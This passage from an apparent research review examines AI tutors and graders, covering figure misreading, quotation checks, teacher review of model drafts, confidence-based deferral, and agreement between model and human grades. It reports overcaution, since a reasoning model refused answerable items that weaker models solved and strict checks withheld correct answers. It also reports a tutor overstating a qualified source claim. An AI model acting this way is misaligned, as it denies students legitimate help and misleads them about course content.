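The case for checking the evidence is stronger when the answer is correct. Of the 68 correct responses by reasoning models, 15 misread the figure, as did eight of the 15 correct responses by non-reasoning models. Comparing answers with a key would catch none of these 23 misreadings. If the tutor explained its solution, it would teach the student to misread the figure, and only checking how the tutor read the figure could prevent that.

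These cases also show that a model's stated reading of a figure may not be what produced its answer. When asked for the area of a triangle on a grid, Grok 2 gave the correct answer, 6, but its description didn't match the figure. A checker who rejects an answer because of a description like that will reject a correct answer. Even when the description is accurate, the checker can't be sure that the model used it.

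### When a person corrects the reading

The physics study by Syal and colleagues comes closest to testing evidence binding. For each of the 34 wrong answers to the figure problems, the model first described the figure. A researcher then corrected anything the model had misidentified, such as the direction of a force or the point where a line crosses an axis, and the model solved the problem.

This fixed all 17 of the errors that Syal and colleagues attributed to vision alone. It fixed seven of eight mixed errors, but only four of nine in which the model made a wrong assumption or applied the wrong physics. In total, it corrected 28 of the 34 wrong answers, which raised accuracy on the figure problems from 74% to 95%.

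So the models could nearly always finish the problem once they had the right reading of the figure, but the study doesn't show whether they can arrive at that reading themselves. Syal and colleagues credit "structured prompting alone," but a researcher who could see the mistake supplied the correction. They had no comparison in which the model described the figure and nobody corrected it. No second person checked that the corrections contained no hints about the physics. Because they reran only the wrong answers, they couldn't see whether the dialogue would have made any right answers wrong.

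Some of the answers would have been correct on a second attempt anyway. When o4-mini failed on one of Croteau and Heffernan's items, simply asking again had about a one in six chance of producing a correct answer. That is far too low to explain 17 out of 17, but it may account for a few of the 28.

Syal and colleagues advise students to ask for a description of the graph before they ask for a solution, and they want developers to build this step into tutoring software. The student then takes over the researcher's job. This is a reasonable habit to teach, but the trial doesn't show that it works for a student who is unsure how to read the graph.

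### Making the evidence easy for students to check

Feng, Tian and Zhao's app, AITutor, is meant to make that job easier. It is for junior-high students in China preparing for the *Zhongkao*, the senior high school entrance exam. As a student scrolls through a solution, the app highlights the line, angle or point that each step refers to. If a step relies on the wrong angle, that angle should light up.

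Twelve students used the app over 12 days. One said she preferred a figure that changed with the text, because homework apps usually show a single diagram above many steps and she has to keep scrolling back to it. Students stopped following an explanation when it mentioned a point, P1, that the diagram didn't show. According to earlier interviews, the student who disliked scrolling would read an explanation only after checking that the model had understood the geometry. But Feng and colleagues didn't measure accuracy or learning, or count how many misreadings the students caught.

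Students short of time wanted the final answer first, and they opened the box for follow-up questions on only 14 of 140 solution screens. If a tutor makes such students approve a list of readings before it shows them anything, they may approve the list without looking at it.

Students are better able to check the evidence when it is their own handwriting, because they know what they wrote. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) had 117 adults work on calculus problems on paper. One group's tutor could read only their typed messages. A second group's tutor also saw the page through a phone camera whenever they asked for help. A third group's tutor saw the page throughout and could comment without being asked.

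One learner in the second group, working on a problem about a boat and a rope, asked whether their work was right so far. The tutor stated the equation it saw on the page, L² = x² + 3², and the rate of −1 meter per second for the rope, and confirmed both. If it had misread either one, the learner could have spotted the mistake at once.

Seeing the page led the tutors to tell learners more often whether their work was right. Such feedback made up 40% of the average learner's messages from the text-only tutor, 63% from the tutor that could see the page on request, and 69% from the one that saw it throughout. Three annotators each judged about 97% of 146 sampled messages to be mathematically correct, which leaves four or five errors. That figure is encouraging, but it doesn't measure only how well the model read handwriting, because the sample included messages from the text-only tutor and all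 three tutors had a reference solution. Kotalwar and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups' test scores after 35 minutes of practice.

The watching tutor followed a rule much like the one for missing figures, waiting if the page was blank or showed a different problem. It waited after 96% of its 5,047 looks at the page, and nearly all of the 167 messages it sent unprompted pointed out a visible error. Getting a usable view of the page was harder, and 52 of the 169 people who entered the study dropped out while setting up the camera, 19 of them because they couldn't keep the page steady and readable.

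### Training models to give better descriptions

Developers can also try to improve how well the model reads pictures. In *See First, Answer Later*, Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a description when given a picture and a question. A second, text-only model then tries to answer the question from the description. The first model earns a reward if the second answers correctly, but the reward is smaller if the description repeats itself, and there is none if the description gives the answer away.

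This extra training raised average accuracy across six benchmarks by between 0.5 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model's other training. The largest gain on questions about charts was from 51.9% to 59.0%. The descriptions also got shorter and slightly more useful, raising the text-only reader's accuracy on one benchmark from 42.5% to 44.3%. These are small gains on a model far weaker than the ones in current tutors, and the benchmarks didn't involve tutoring.

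A tutor could use the idea of the text-only reader without any training. It could give a second model the list of readings, without the figure, and ask for a solution. If the second model can't solve the problem, the list is probably missing something. But this tests only whether the list is complete. If the tutor misread a parallelogram as "base 3, height 7", the second model would still work out an area of 21. A tutor with no answer key couldn't catch this mistake, which training detects by checking the area against the known answer.

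### Quotations from course materials

For questions about a textbook or a lecture, the evidence is a passage of text. Many tutors find it with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a chosen set of documents for passages that match the student's question and adds them to the model's prompt. A mathematics tutor might search a prealgebra textbook split by its developers into subsections. If a student asks why two negatives multiply to make a positive, the model gets the book's explanation and can rephrase it for her. If the book doesn't cover her question, the search finds nothing useful and the model relies on its training.

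Retrieval controls which passages the model gets, but the model can still misstate them. A designer can require the model to quote the passage that supports its answer and have software check the quotation. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* reports a small trial of this with CourseChat, a tutor at the University of Lethbridge's business school. The researchers used a larger model than the one in use and required it to list its sources and exact quotations before its answer. Software checked that the sources were current, that the quotations matched them word for word, and that the answer cited them by the right numbers. If a draft failed, the student would see a fixed message about a gap in the course materials.

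On 12 stored test cases, nine answers passed and three did not. Two of the three were to questions that the materials couldn't answer, and the third was to an answerable follow-up question. One of the nine that passed was materially wrong because the model had turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee.

The program can confirm that the quoted words are in the book, but a quotation can be exact while the sentence based on it drops a "may." Catching that takes a reader who understands both sentences. In the parallelogram problem, the model misread the source and reasoned correctly from its misreading, whereas here it can copy the source perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

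The new setup gave better answers than the smaller model already in use for five of the 12 cases and worse ones for three, so the researchers never switched it on. Because they had changed the model, the prompt and the checks together, it is impossible to tell whether the quotations helped or hurt.

The trial in *EduWild* has the same limitation on a larger scale. The chatbots received several instructions at once, including one to ground their claims, so nobody can tell which ones reduced the errors.

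### Unsupported answers and needless refusals

Any check on evidence can let a bad answer through or hold back a good one. CourseChat's check made each mistake once in 12 cases. Loosening it to let through the answer to the follow-up question would risk also letting through more claims like the one about cash, while tightening it would leave more students with the message about a gap.

Refusing to answer involves the same trade-off, since a cautious model spares students some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. In Croteau and Heffernan's audit, the reasoning model refused eight of the 15 items that only the non-reasoning models solved, even though the figure was present and a generally weaker model had answered correctly.

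How useful a check is depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a check stops 80% of answers based on a bad reading and mistakenly stops 10% of those based on a good one. If 40 answers in 100 are bad, which is close to the rate for o3 and o4-mini on the middle-school items, the check stops 32 bad answers and 6 good ones. If a newer model gets only 10 in 100 wrong, the same check stops 8 bad answers and 9 good ones. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any check whose accuracy stays the same while the models improve.

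The second trade-off could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal, which depends on what the student gets instead of an answer. For a published item, the tutor can show a teacher's hint, so a needless refusal does her little harm. But if she photographs a worksheet at nine in the evening, there may be no hint to show, and a needless refusal would then leave her without help on a problem the model had solved correctly.

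## The case for sending doubtful answers to a person

Supporters of deferral want a person to take over when a check holds back a doubtful answer. They would let the model do what it does reliably and spend human time on the rest. A teacher who reads everything the model writes spends most of her time on messages that were fine, but if she reads none of it, she misses errors she could have corrected in seconds.

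The argument requires that people do better than models on some cases, even if not in general, and that the system can identify those cases at least roughly. The second requirement is harder to meet.

### Three ways to involve a person

Suppose again that a student correctly types 6 for the tank, but the model misreads the scale and drafts a reply telling her to look at the graph again. In some systems a teacher approves every message, so the teacher reads this draft and deletes it. Other systems defer selectively, sending the draft to a teacher only if there is some sign that the model is unsure. Otherwise the student sees it at once. In a third arrangement the teacher runs the conversation and the bad draft is one of several suggestions from the model, which the teacher can ignore.

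Selective deferral is the only design that lets the model act alone and so could free most of the teacher's time. It also has the least classroom evidence. Researchers have run randomized trials of approval and of advice with real students, but they have mostly studied selective deferral on sets of answers that people had already graded.

### A teacher approves every message

The best-known test of full approval is the LearnLM trial, which Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. Students who got a unit's first question wrong received help and then tried it again.

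For 91 of the students, that help was a stored hint about the option they had picked. The other 74 went into a text chat. For each session, the platform randomly selected whether one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, would chat with the student directly or supervise LearnLM. Supervising tutors approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's drafts, and were supposed to keep revising until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

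LearnLM had an easier task than many AI tutors because it never had to solve a problem unaided. Its prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, and written explanations of the misconception and the correct solution. The tutors sent 2,691 of its 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Some of their edits only deleted an emoji. The most common change was to the pace (44.3% of edits), typically because a student had the answer and wanted to get back to the lesson, but LearnLM's draft kept asking why. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or corrected its context, and 19.5% changed its tone.

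The researchers count five factual errors, the source of Christodoulou's figure of 0.14%. In one, LearnLM told a student that she had chosen "Certain" when she had chosen "Impossible." But the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, and nobody rechecked the 2,691 they had approved, so five is a minimum.

| Outcome after the help | Stored hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
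|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the stored hints at getting students to correct their answer to the current question. A student who ruled out her first choice and guessed would have been right a third of the time. The hints may look slightly worse than they are, because the researchers counted chats as hints if students canceled them before they began, and students who cancel may be less willing.

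The comparison between supervised LearnLM and human tutors is much less certain. The difference on the next unit was 5.5 percentage points in LearnLM's favor, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, meaning that under the researchers' statistical model there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range. The interval includes zero, although the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM is better. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 704 answers in this comparison came from at most 74 students, and the analysis adjusted for each student's earlier performance but not for repeated answers by the same student.

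If the advantage is real, it most likely comes from the style of tutoring. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, who co-led the trial, suggests that LearnLM made students explain their thinking, as instructed, while experienced teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly.

These results don't show how LearnLM would do without a supervisor. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a short summary of research on tutoring, says they suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own," but no student in the trial used LearnLM on its own. To measure the effect of supervision, the researchers would have needed to compare supervised tutoring with a group that received LearnLM's messages unchecked. Eedi's plan for a second trial, with 1,200 students in four groups, doesn't include that comparison either.

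Approving every message also saves little time. After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played students, opening a new chat every minute until the tutors could no longer cope. A tutor working alone handled 2.3 chats at once, while one supervising LearnLM handled 3.5. But the supervised chats lasted longer (5.1 minutes against 3.9), so output rose only from about 35 sessions an hour to 41. At the average British rate for an online tutor, the cost of a session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86, including less than half a penny for LearnLM.

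These costs help explain why Eedi wants to move from a tutor who approves everything to a moderator who gets an alert when a chat goes off track. Deciding what should set off the alert is difficult. The tutors' most common reason for stepping in was that a student had had enough, and a score of the model's confidence in its mathematics would not detect that.

### A teacher teaches and the model advises

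*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the advisory arrangement with 783 tutors and more than 1,000 students in a school district in the southern United States. The tutors taught mathematics by text chat in the spring of 2024. A randomly chosen group had a button that suggested three replies to a student's mistake. These tutors could pick one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

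Students whose tutors had the button passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others (p < 0.01). Students of tutors the company had rated low gained the most. Their pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, matching that of students whose higher-rated tutors had no button. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the button in a session, rather than just having it, raised the pass rate by 14 points. Given the overall gain of 4 points, that implies tutors used it in a little under a third of sessions.

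The tutors with the button more often asked students to explain their reasoning and less often offered generic praise. In interviews, some complained that they had to simplify suggestions that were "too smart" for the student's grade. Students' ratings of their tutors did not change detectably. The trial wasn't designed to measure effects on end-of-year tests, and Wang and colleagues roughly estimate a small full-year effect of 0.024 standard deviations. But they also estimate that the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

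This is good evidence for giving advice to tutors, especially inexperienced ones. It is only indirect evidence for deferral, because a person was already in every conversation and the tool didn't save that person any time.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tried something similar with essays in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The course had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each item on the grading rubric, their system, FeedbackWriter, highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The teaching assistant could reverse the judgment, and the comment box stayed empty until she added text. Each teaching assistant used the suggestions for one of two assignments but not the other.

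Students who received feedback written with the suggestions produced revisions that scored about 5 percentage points higher on the rubric, or half a standard deviation. But GPT-4o awarded those scores using the same procedure that had generated the suggestions, so some students may simply have revised to fit how GPT-4o applies the rubric. An expert who graded 60 of the essays agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of rubric items. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with her only about one percentage point more often, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the rubric and would remain with a better model.

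Lu and colleagues found no difference between the groups on a later test of the economics. Their analysis controlled for the quality of the revised essay, which could hide any learning that came from revising better. The raw averages were 59% with the suggestions and 56% without, but that gap isn't evidence of a hidden benefit, because the group without suggestions had more of its scores from the second test, on which everyone did far worse.

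The assistants saved no time. They overruled 11.3% of the model's judgments, mostly on the first assignment, where they reversed nearly five per first draft. On the second assignment, where the instructors' rubric was more explicit, they reversed fewer than one per draft. A course that wants fewer doubtful cases may therefore gain more from an hour spent making the rubric more explicit than from an hour of review. Lu and colleagues had no group that received unreviewed feedback from the model, so their study, like the LearnLM trial, did not measure the value of the review itself.

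### How a system picks out the doubtful cases

In selective grading, the model grades every answer, and each grade gets a confidence score. A program accepts the grades that score above a threshold, and a teacher grades the rest. Coverage is the share of answers whose grades the program accepts.

Suppose a teacher and the model both grade 200 answers that were not used to train the model. With the threshold at 0.9, the model keeps 80 answers and gets 2 of them wrong, for 40% coverage and 2.5% error. With the threshold at 0.7, it keeps 140 and gets 14 wrong, for 70% coverage and 10% error. Of these two thresholds, a school that accepts at most 5% error has to choose 0.9 and leave the teacher to grade the other 60% of the answers. If the model had trained on the 200 answers, it would do better on them than on new ones, and the school would set the threshold too low.

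A model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated, as when it gives 90% confidence to grades that are right only 70% of the time. They can also rank answers badly, with wrong grades scoring as high as right ones. Calibration is easier to fix, because a program can rescale the scores once it has some graded answers to compare them with. Rescaling does little to fix a bad ranking, and the choice of which answers to send to a person depends mainly on the ranking.

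Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, built a complete system of this kind around Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. To get a confidence score, they compute the model's log-probability for each possible grade, divide them all by the same number, called the temperature, and convert the results back into probabilities. The grade with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence score. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The best temperature was 0.34 for a university data-mining exam and 1.82 for a set of engineering courses, so a school can't reuse one subject's temperature for another.

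The system also learns from the teacher. In one illustration, the model grades a student's answer 3 out of 5 with 40% confidence. The system sends the answer to a teacher, who changes the grade to 4, and then trains the model on her correction. When a similar answer turns up later, the model grades it 4 with 80% confidence, and the system doesn't send it to the teacher.

Raikote and colleagues set a quality target of 0.80 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They report that the system can grade 35% to 65% of responses at that standard. However, it met the target on only two of three datasets, with coverage of 35.1% (only about 46 exam answers) and 44.6%. On the third, of elementary-school science answers, it reached at most 0.76. The range of 35% to 65% also partly reflects the researchers' choice, since they looked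 for thresholds that kept coverage roughly within it.

The tradeoff is clearest in the engineering answers. With the threshold at 0.5, the system kept 90% of the grades and scored 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased the score to 0.84, but the system kept only 45% of the grades. No teacher took part in these tests. The datasets' own grades stood in for a teacher's corrections, which assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

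### Which confidence score to use

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared this with two alternatives: the probability the model assigned to its "yes" or "no" verdict, and the agreement among five runs. They tested all three methods on seven downloadable models and three sets of science answers. The scores the models gave when asked were the best calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 or 24 for the other two methods.

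None of the three separated right grades from wrong ones well. Even for the best-calibrated model, a randomly chosen right grade had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about two times in three. The scores also bunched near the top, so a teacher who set a reasonable-sounding threshold of 0.7 would have deferred almost nothing. For instance, the five runs were unanimous on 89.5% of answers, although the models were right on only about three-quarters.

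Coverage was therefore low. If a school would accept no more than 5% error, the model could keep 11.5% and 19.5% of its grades in the two best results that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues highlight. On long chemistry answers, the larger models averaged less than 4% coverage even with 10% error allowed. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so coverage should be higher with today's best models, but it needs to be measured for each new model and subject.

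Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ranked the scores differently in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*. After they rescaled every score against a sample of human grades, agreement between runs had the smallest average gap (3 points, compared with 5 for the model's own statement). The two results are compatible because Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw scores, so they measured which score works best without any graded answers, while Cong and colleagues measured which works best with some.

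Cong and colleagues then added information the model doesn't have. They sorted students' answers into groups with similar wording and looked at how human graders had marked each group. A new answer was probably easy to grade if nearly all the answers in its group had the same mark, and probably ambiguous if the marks were mixed. Combining this with the model's three confidence scores worked much better than any of them alone. Without deferral, the model graded 70% of the answers correctly. When the 40% with the lowest combined confidence went to a person, the model graded about 90% of the rest correctly.

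That is a large improvement, but one in ten of the grades nobody reviews is still wrong. The improvement also required several hundred human-graded answers from the same pool as the test answers. A course that reuses its questions every year will have those answers, but a tutor given a photographed worksheet won't.

Checking for one known kind of fault may work better than using a general score. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, studied handwritten homework from a university course on electric circuits. One model transcribed each page and another graded the transcription. The researchers collected typical transcription errors from 11 students' work, such as a dropped minus sign or a wrongly described circuit, then used a model to search for similar errors in the work of 18 other students. If the model flagged a possible error with low confidence, the solution went to the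 teaching assistant. A model regraded the others.

Only 3.3% or 4.4% of solutions went to the assistant, depending on which model transcribed them. The share with exactly the right deductions rose from 69.9% to 74.4% in the first case and from 66.9% to 75.8% in the second. At least half of the larger gain came from the model's second attempt, because the number of correctly graded solutions rose by about 73 and the assistant saw only about 36 of the 821. The procedure rechecked only solutions that had lost points, so it could correct unfair deductions but not undeserved full marks.

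### When a case is worth a person's time

A threshold based on a tolerated error rate ignores what a review costs and how often the reviewer is wrong. A better rule compares the expected cost of the two choices for each answer. Let *m* be the chance that the model's grade is wrong, *h* the chance that the reviewer's would be, *C* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. Accepting the model's grade costs *mC* on average. Sending it to the reviewer costs *R* + *hC*. Deferral is cheaper when *R* + *hC* is less than *mC*, or in other words when

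(*m* − *h*) × *C* > *R*

Suppose a class produces 1,000 responses. The model has high confidence on 600 of them and gets 3% of those wrong. It has low confidence on the other 400 and gets 25% of those wrong. Each review counts as a loss of 1 (a minute of a teacher's time, say), each error counts as a loss of 8, and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Errors that remain | Total cost |
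|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 18 + 100 = 118 | 944 |
| Review the 400 | 400 | 18 + 20 = 38 | 704 |
| Review all 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 1,400 |

Reviewing an unsure response prevents 0.20 errors on average, which saves 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 at a cost of 1. Reviewing a confident response adds errors on average, because the reviewer errs more often than the model. A reviewer would probably make fewer mistakes on the easy responses, but even a perfect one would save only 0.03 × 8 = 0.24 per response, about a quarter of the review's cost.

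With these values, deferral is worthwhile when the model's error rate is above 17.5% (the reviewer's 5% plus 1 ÷ 8). If a better model got only 15% of the hard responses wrong, reviewing them would no longer be worthwhile. The cut-off falls to 10% if an error counts as 20 instead of 8, so a permanent grade should go to a person at a lower error rate than a hint that a student can ignore.

The saving depends on whether the system can find the right 400 responses. If the confidence score were useless and the system sent 400 responses to the teacher at random, the total would be about 1,126, worse than with no review at all. Real scores fall between random selection and the clean split in the table. Cong and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that does best on accuracy and saved effort together, but we can't know how much effort a point of accuracy is worth without putting a value on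 errors.

Whether sending an answer to a person helps depends on the reviewer's error rate as well as the model's. Sun and colleagues compared the course's own graduate teaching assistant with expert graders on 513 of the circuit solutions. The teaching assistant agreed with the experts 83.6% of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake, while GPT-5.1, grading from the better transcriptions, agreed up to 87.9% of the time. On the exact points to deduct, the teaching assistant agreed with the experts more often than GPT-5.1 did, at 81.3% compared with 74.3%. Sending randomly chosen solutions to this teaching assistant would therefore have made grading less reliable for detecting mistakes but more reliable for deducting points.

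The rule also assumes that the reviewer judges the work independently. A reviewer who starts from the model's grade may miss some of the model's errors, which raises *h* on the cases that review is meant to correct.

### What the student sees while she waits

A review also makes the student wait. The delay does almost no harm for homework due back on Friday, but in a live lesson a few minutes may be enough for a student to give up. If *W* is the harm from the wait, deferral is worthwhile only when (*m* − *h*) × *C* is greater than *R* + *W*. In the example above, reviewing the hard responses is no longer worthwhile if *W* is greater than 0.6.

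Waits also grow faster than the number of deferred cases. A single teacher who needs an average of two minutes per case can handle 30 an hour. If 15 cases an hour arrive at random moments, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of two minutes before she starts on a case. If a stricter threshold raises the number to 24 an hour, the average wait is eight minutes. The threshold that looks best on stored answers may therefore be too strict for a classroom where thirty students are working at once.

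In the LearnLM trial, the tutors were on call during class hours, and a student who didn't want to wait could cancel the chat and get the stored hint immediately. A system could instead show the hint first and call a tutor only if the student's next answer was wrong. About two-thirds of students who got a hint in the trial answered correctly on their next try, so the queue for tutors would be much shorter. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses among the three remaining options, and nobody in these trials tested this order, but it would at least give every student something to do while waiting.

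Without a stored hint, the system's options are worse. It can move the student to another problem, but then the teacher's reply arrives after the student has stopped thinking about the first one. It can show the model's answer with a warning that nobody has checked it, but the student still sees the doubtful answer. A score is easier to hold back, because the system can leave the learner model unchanged and keep using it to choose problems until the teacher decides.

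All of this assumes that a teacher is on duty. When nobody is, deferral may mean no answer until the next day.

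## The case for using the model's output directly

When no staff are on duty in the evening, an AI tutor can still show a student the model's answer within seconds. People who favor this compare that answer with what the student would otherwise get, which may be a general hint, a refusal or a reply the next day.

The argument for using the model's output directly has grown stronger as models have improved. On some kinds of schoolwork, a current model's grades differ from a teacher's by about as much as two teachers' grades differ from each other. If the reviewer makes as many mistakes as the model, review isn't worthwhile, however harmful an error would be. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Stored hints miss mistakes that nobody foresaw, checks on evidence hold back good answers, and the tutors who read every LearnLM draft sent three-quarters of them unchanged.

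Anyone who lets a chatbot answer students without a reviewer is already using the model's output directly, but few researchers defend doing so for grades that count. Schaus and Ronval (2026) come closest in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*. They conclude that models can grade handwritten exams reliably and cheaply, but still suggest human review or automatic flagging when an answer runs outside its box on the page. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) accept direct use for practice problems but not for exams.

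### Correlation, exact agreement and chance

Grading studies measure agreement in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose five students take a 20-point test with a pass mark of 10, and the model gives each of them two points less than the teacher does.

| Student | Teacher's mark | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| C | 11 | 9 |
| D | 14 | 12 |
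| E | 17 | 15 |

Correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line. Here it is a perfect 1, because the model keeps the students in the same order with the same gaps between them. Exact agreement, the share of students who get the same mark from both graders, is zero. The teacher passes four students and the model passes two. Kortemeyer points out in *What a difference two years make* (2026) that a grader who halved every mark would also have a perfect correlation.

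Exact agreement can mislead in the other direction. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader who marks everything correct will agree with the teacher 90% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the grader who reads nothing, both kinds of agreement are 0.90, so kappa is 0.

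For marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa or the closely related Lin's concordance. Both fall when one grader is consistently harsher. For the five students above, each is 0.83.

All these measures compare the model with a person, and none of them can settle who was right when the two differ.

### Handwritten mathematics

Schaus and Ronval used 1,752 handwritten copies from the June 2026 entrance examination for civil engineering in French-speaking Belgium, which teams of four to seven people per subject had already graded. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast model from Google's cheaper range, received an image of each answer and a list of criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. The model decided only whether the answer met each criterion, and ordinary software added up the points.

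In their worked example, the student must solve sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1 for 8 points. The student correctly reaches cos²(2x) = 1/3 but takes only the positive square root, so loses some solutions. The model judged that the solution met four of the five criteria, withheld the 2 points for the missing case, explained why, and awarded 6 of the 8 points.

| Exam | Maximum | Correlation with people | Average bias | Average size of difference | Same pass/fail result |
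|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 40 | 0.966 | −1.10 | 1.89 | 92.0% |
| Analysis | 50 | 0.944 | +0.53 | 2.78 | 89.0% |
| Algebra | 20 | 0.940 | −0.09 | 1.19 | 88.6% |
| Trigonometry | 20 | 0.919 | −0.67 | 1.42 | 85.3% |

Lin's concordance was between 0.91 and 0.96, which rules out a large shift like the one in the five-student example. Still, the model and the human graders disagreed about whether 65 of the 442 trigonometry students had passed. Nearly all the pass/fail disagreements across the four exams involved students within 1.5 points of the pass mark. A second team of human graders might have disagreed with the first about as often, but nobody regraded the copies, so we can't tell from this study whether the model is as consistent as a person.

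The model's grades are consistent across runs. Schaus and Ronval had it grade the geometry exam four times, and a student's total differed between two runs by an average of 0.58 points out of 40. In 67.5% of comparisons, the student got the same total. Only 23 of the 435 students passed in some runs and failed in others.

Human graders caused some of the disagreements. When Schaus and Ronval checked the few copies with very different scores, they found cases where a grader had marked a blank page by clicking "100% correct answer" instead of the neighboring "question not answered." They don't report how many of these cases they found.

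To get these results, the researchers rewrote the instructors' rubrics to be more explicit and tried the wording on up to five copies per question, so a teacher who just asks a chatbot for a grade should expect worse results. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 graded almost without bias when it had the lecturer's solution, but gave students about 6 points too many out of 100 when it didn't.

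### The same physics exam in 2024 and 2026

Kortemeyer's study shows how fast this has changed. Three successive AI systems graded 252 students' solutions to a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. The table gives *R*², the square of the correlation between each system's scores and the teaching assistants' scores.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-6 Astra |
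| What it graded | A transcription | A transcription | The original pages |
| Whole exam | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.94 |
| A derivation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| A numerical calculation | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| A diagram | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The diagram showed temperature and entropy in an aircraft engine. In the earlier systems, one model described the drawing in words and another graded the description, so the second model couldn't grade a curve that the description left out. GPT-6 Astra worked from the drawing itself. Kortemeyer also changed the rubric and other parts of the system, so the improvement isn't due to the model alone.

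The whole-exam result for 2026 shows a milder version of the two-point problem. The best-fit line has a slope of almost exactly 1 and an intercept of 1.85 points, so the model gave students at every level nearly two points more, on average, than the assistants did. This difference is small on an exam worth 69.5 points, but the correlation of 0.97 does not reveal it.

Each system also had a rule for deciding which scores to keep without human review. In 2024, the model graded every exam ten times, and the system kept an exam if the ten scores varied little and the total was above one point. It kept 84.1% of the exams, but *R*² rose only from 0.46 to 0.49. Ten runs on the same faulty transcription can all produce the same wrong score.

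The 2025 rule compared each decision with a statistical prediction based on the student's other results and the criterion's difficulty, and set surprising decisions aside. *R*² was 0.72 when the system kept 80% of decisions, 0.91 when it kept 50% and 0.96 when it kept 21%. At the two stricter settings, it kept only decisions to award credit.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra itself flagged parts of the exam for human review, for reasons such as illegible writing, two conflicting final answers or an unclear rubric. The system kept 62.8% of decisions without review, and these had an *R*² of 0.98. The best of the three systems therefore still sent more than a third of the work to a person, although one doubtful criterion was enough to send a whole part of the exam to review.

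Kortemeyer warns against reading too much into agreement between totals. Suppose part of a question has four criteria worth one point each, and the assistant awards the first two while the model awards the last two. Both give 2 points but disagree on every criterion. This matters more for a tutor than for an exam because a tutor may record each criterion as evidence about a separate skill, and here all four records would be wrong. Kortemeyer still wants instructors to decide what deserves credit and to settle disputes.

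### When the rubric leaves room for judgment

Human graders also disagree with each other. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, had two faculty members independently regrade 291 criteria from undergraduate exams. Agreement (weighted kappa) averaged 0.55 between pairs of human graders and reached 0.73 between the best model and the original examiner. The model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had fine-tuned it on marked exam answers, which gave it a chance to learn how strict this examiner was, while the two faculty members applied their own standards.

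*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) examines which judgments make scoring unreliable. Four physics instructors and GPT-4o graded 20 handwritten answers to a problem about a stone thrown from a roof. They scored the first ten by rating six broad skills from 0 to 3, and the other ten with a checklist that gave points for particular steps.

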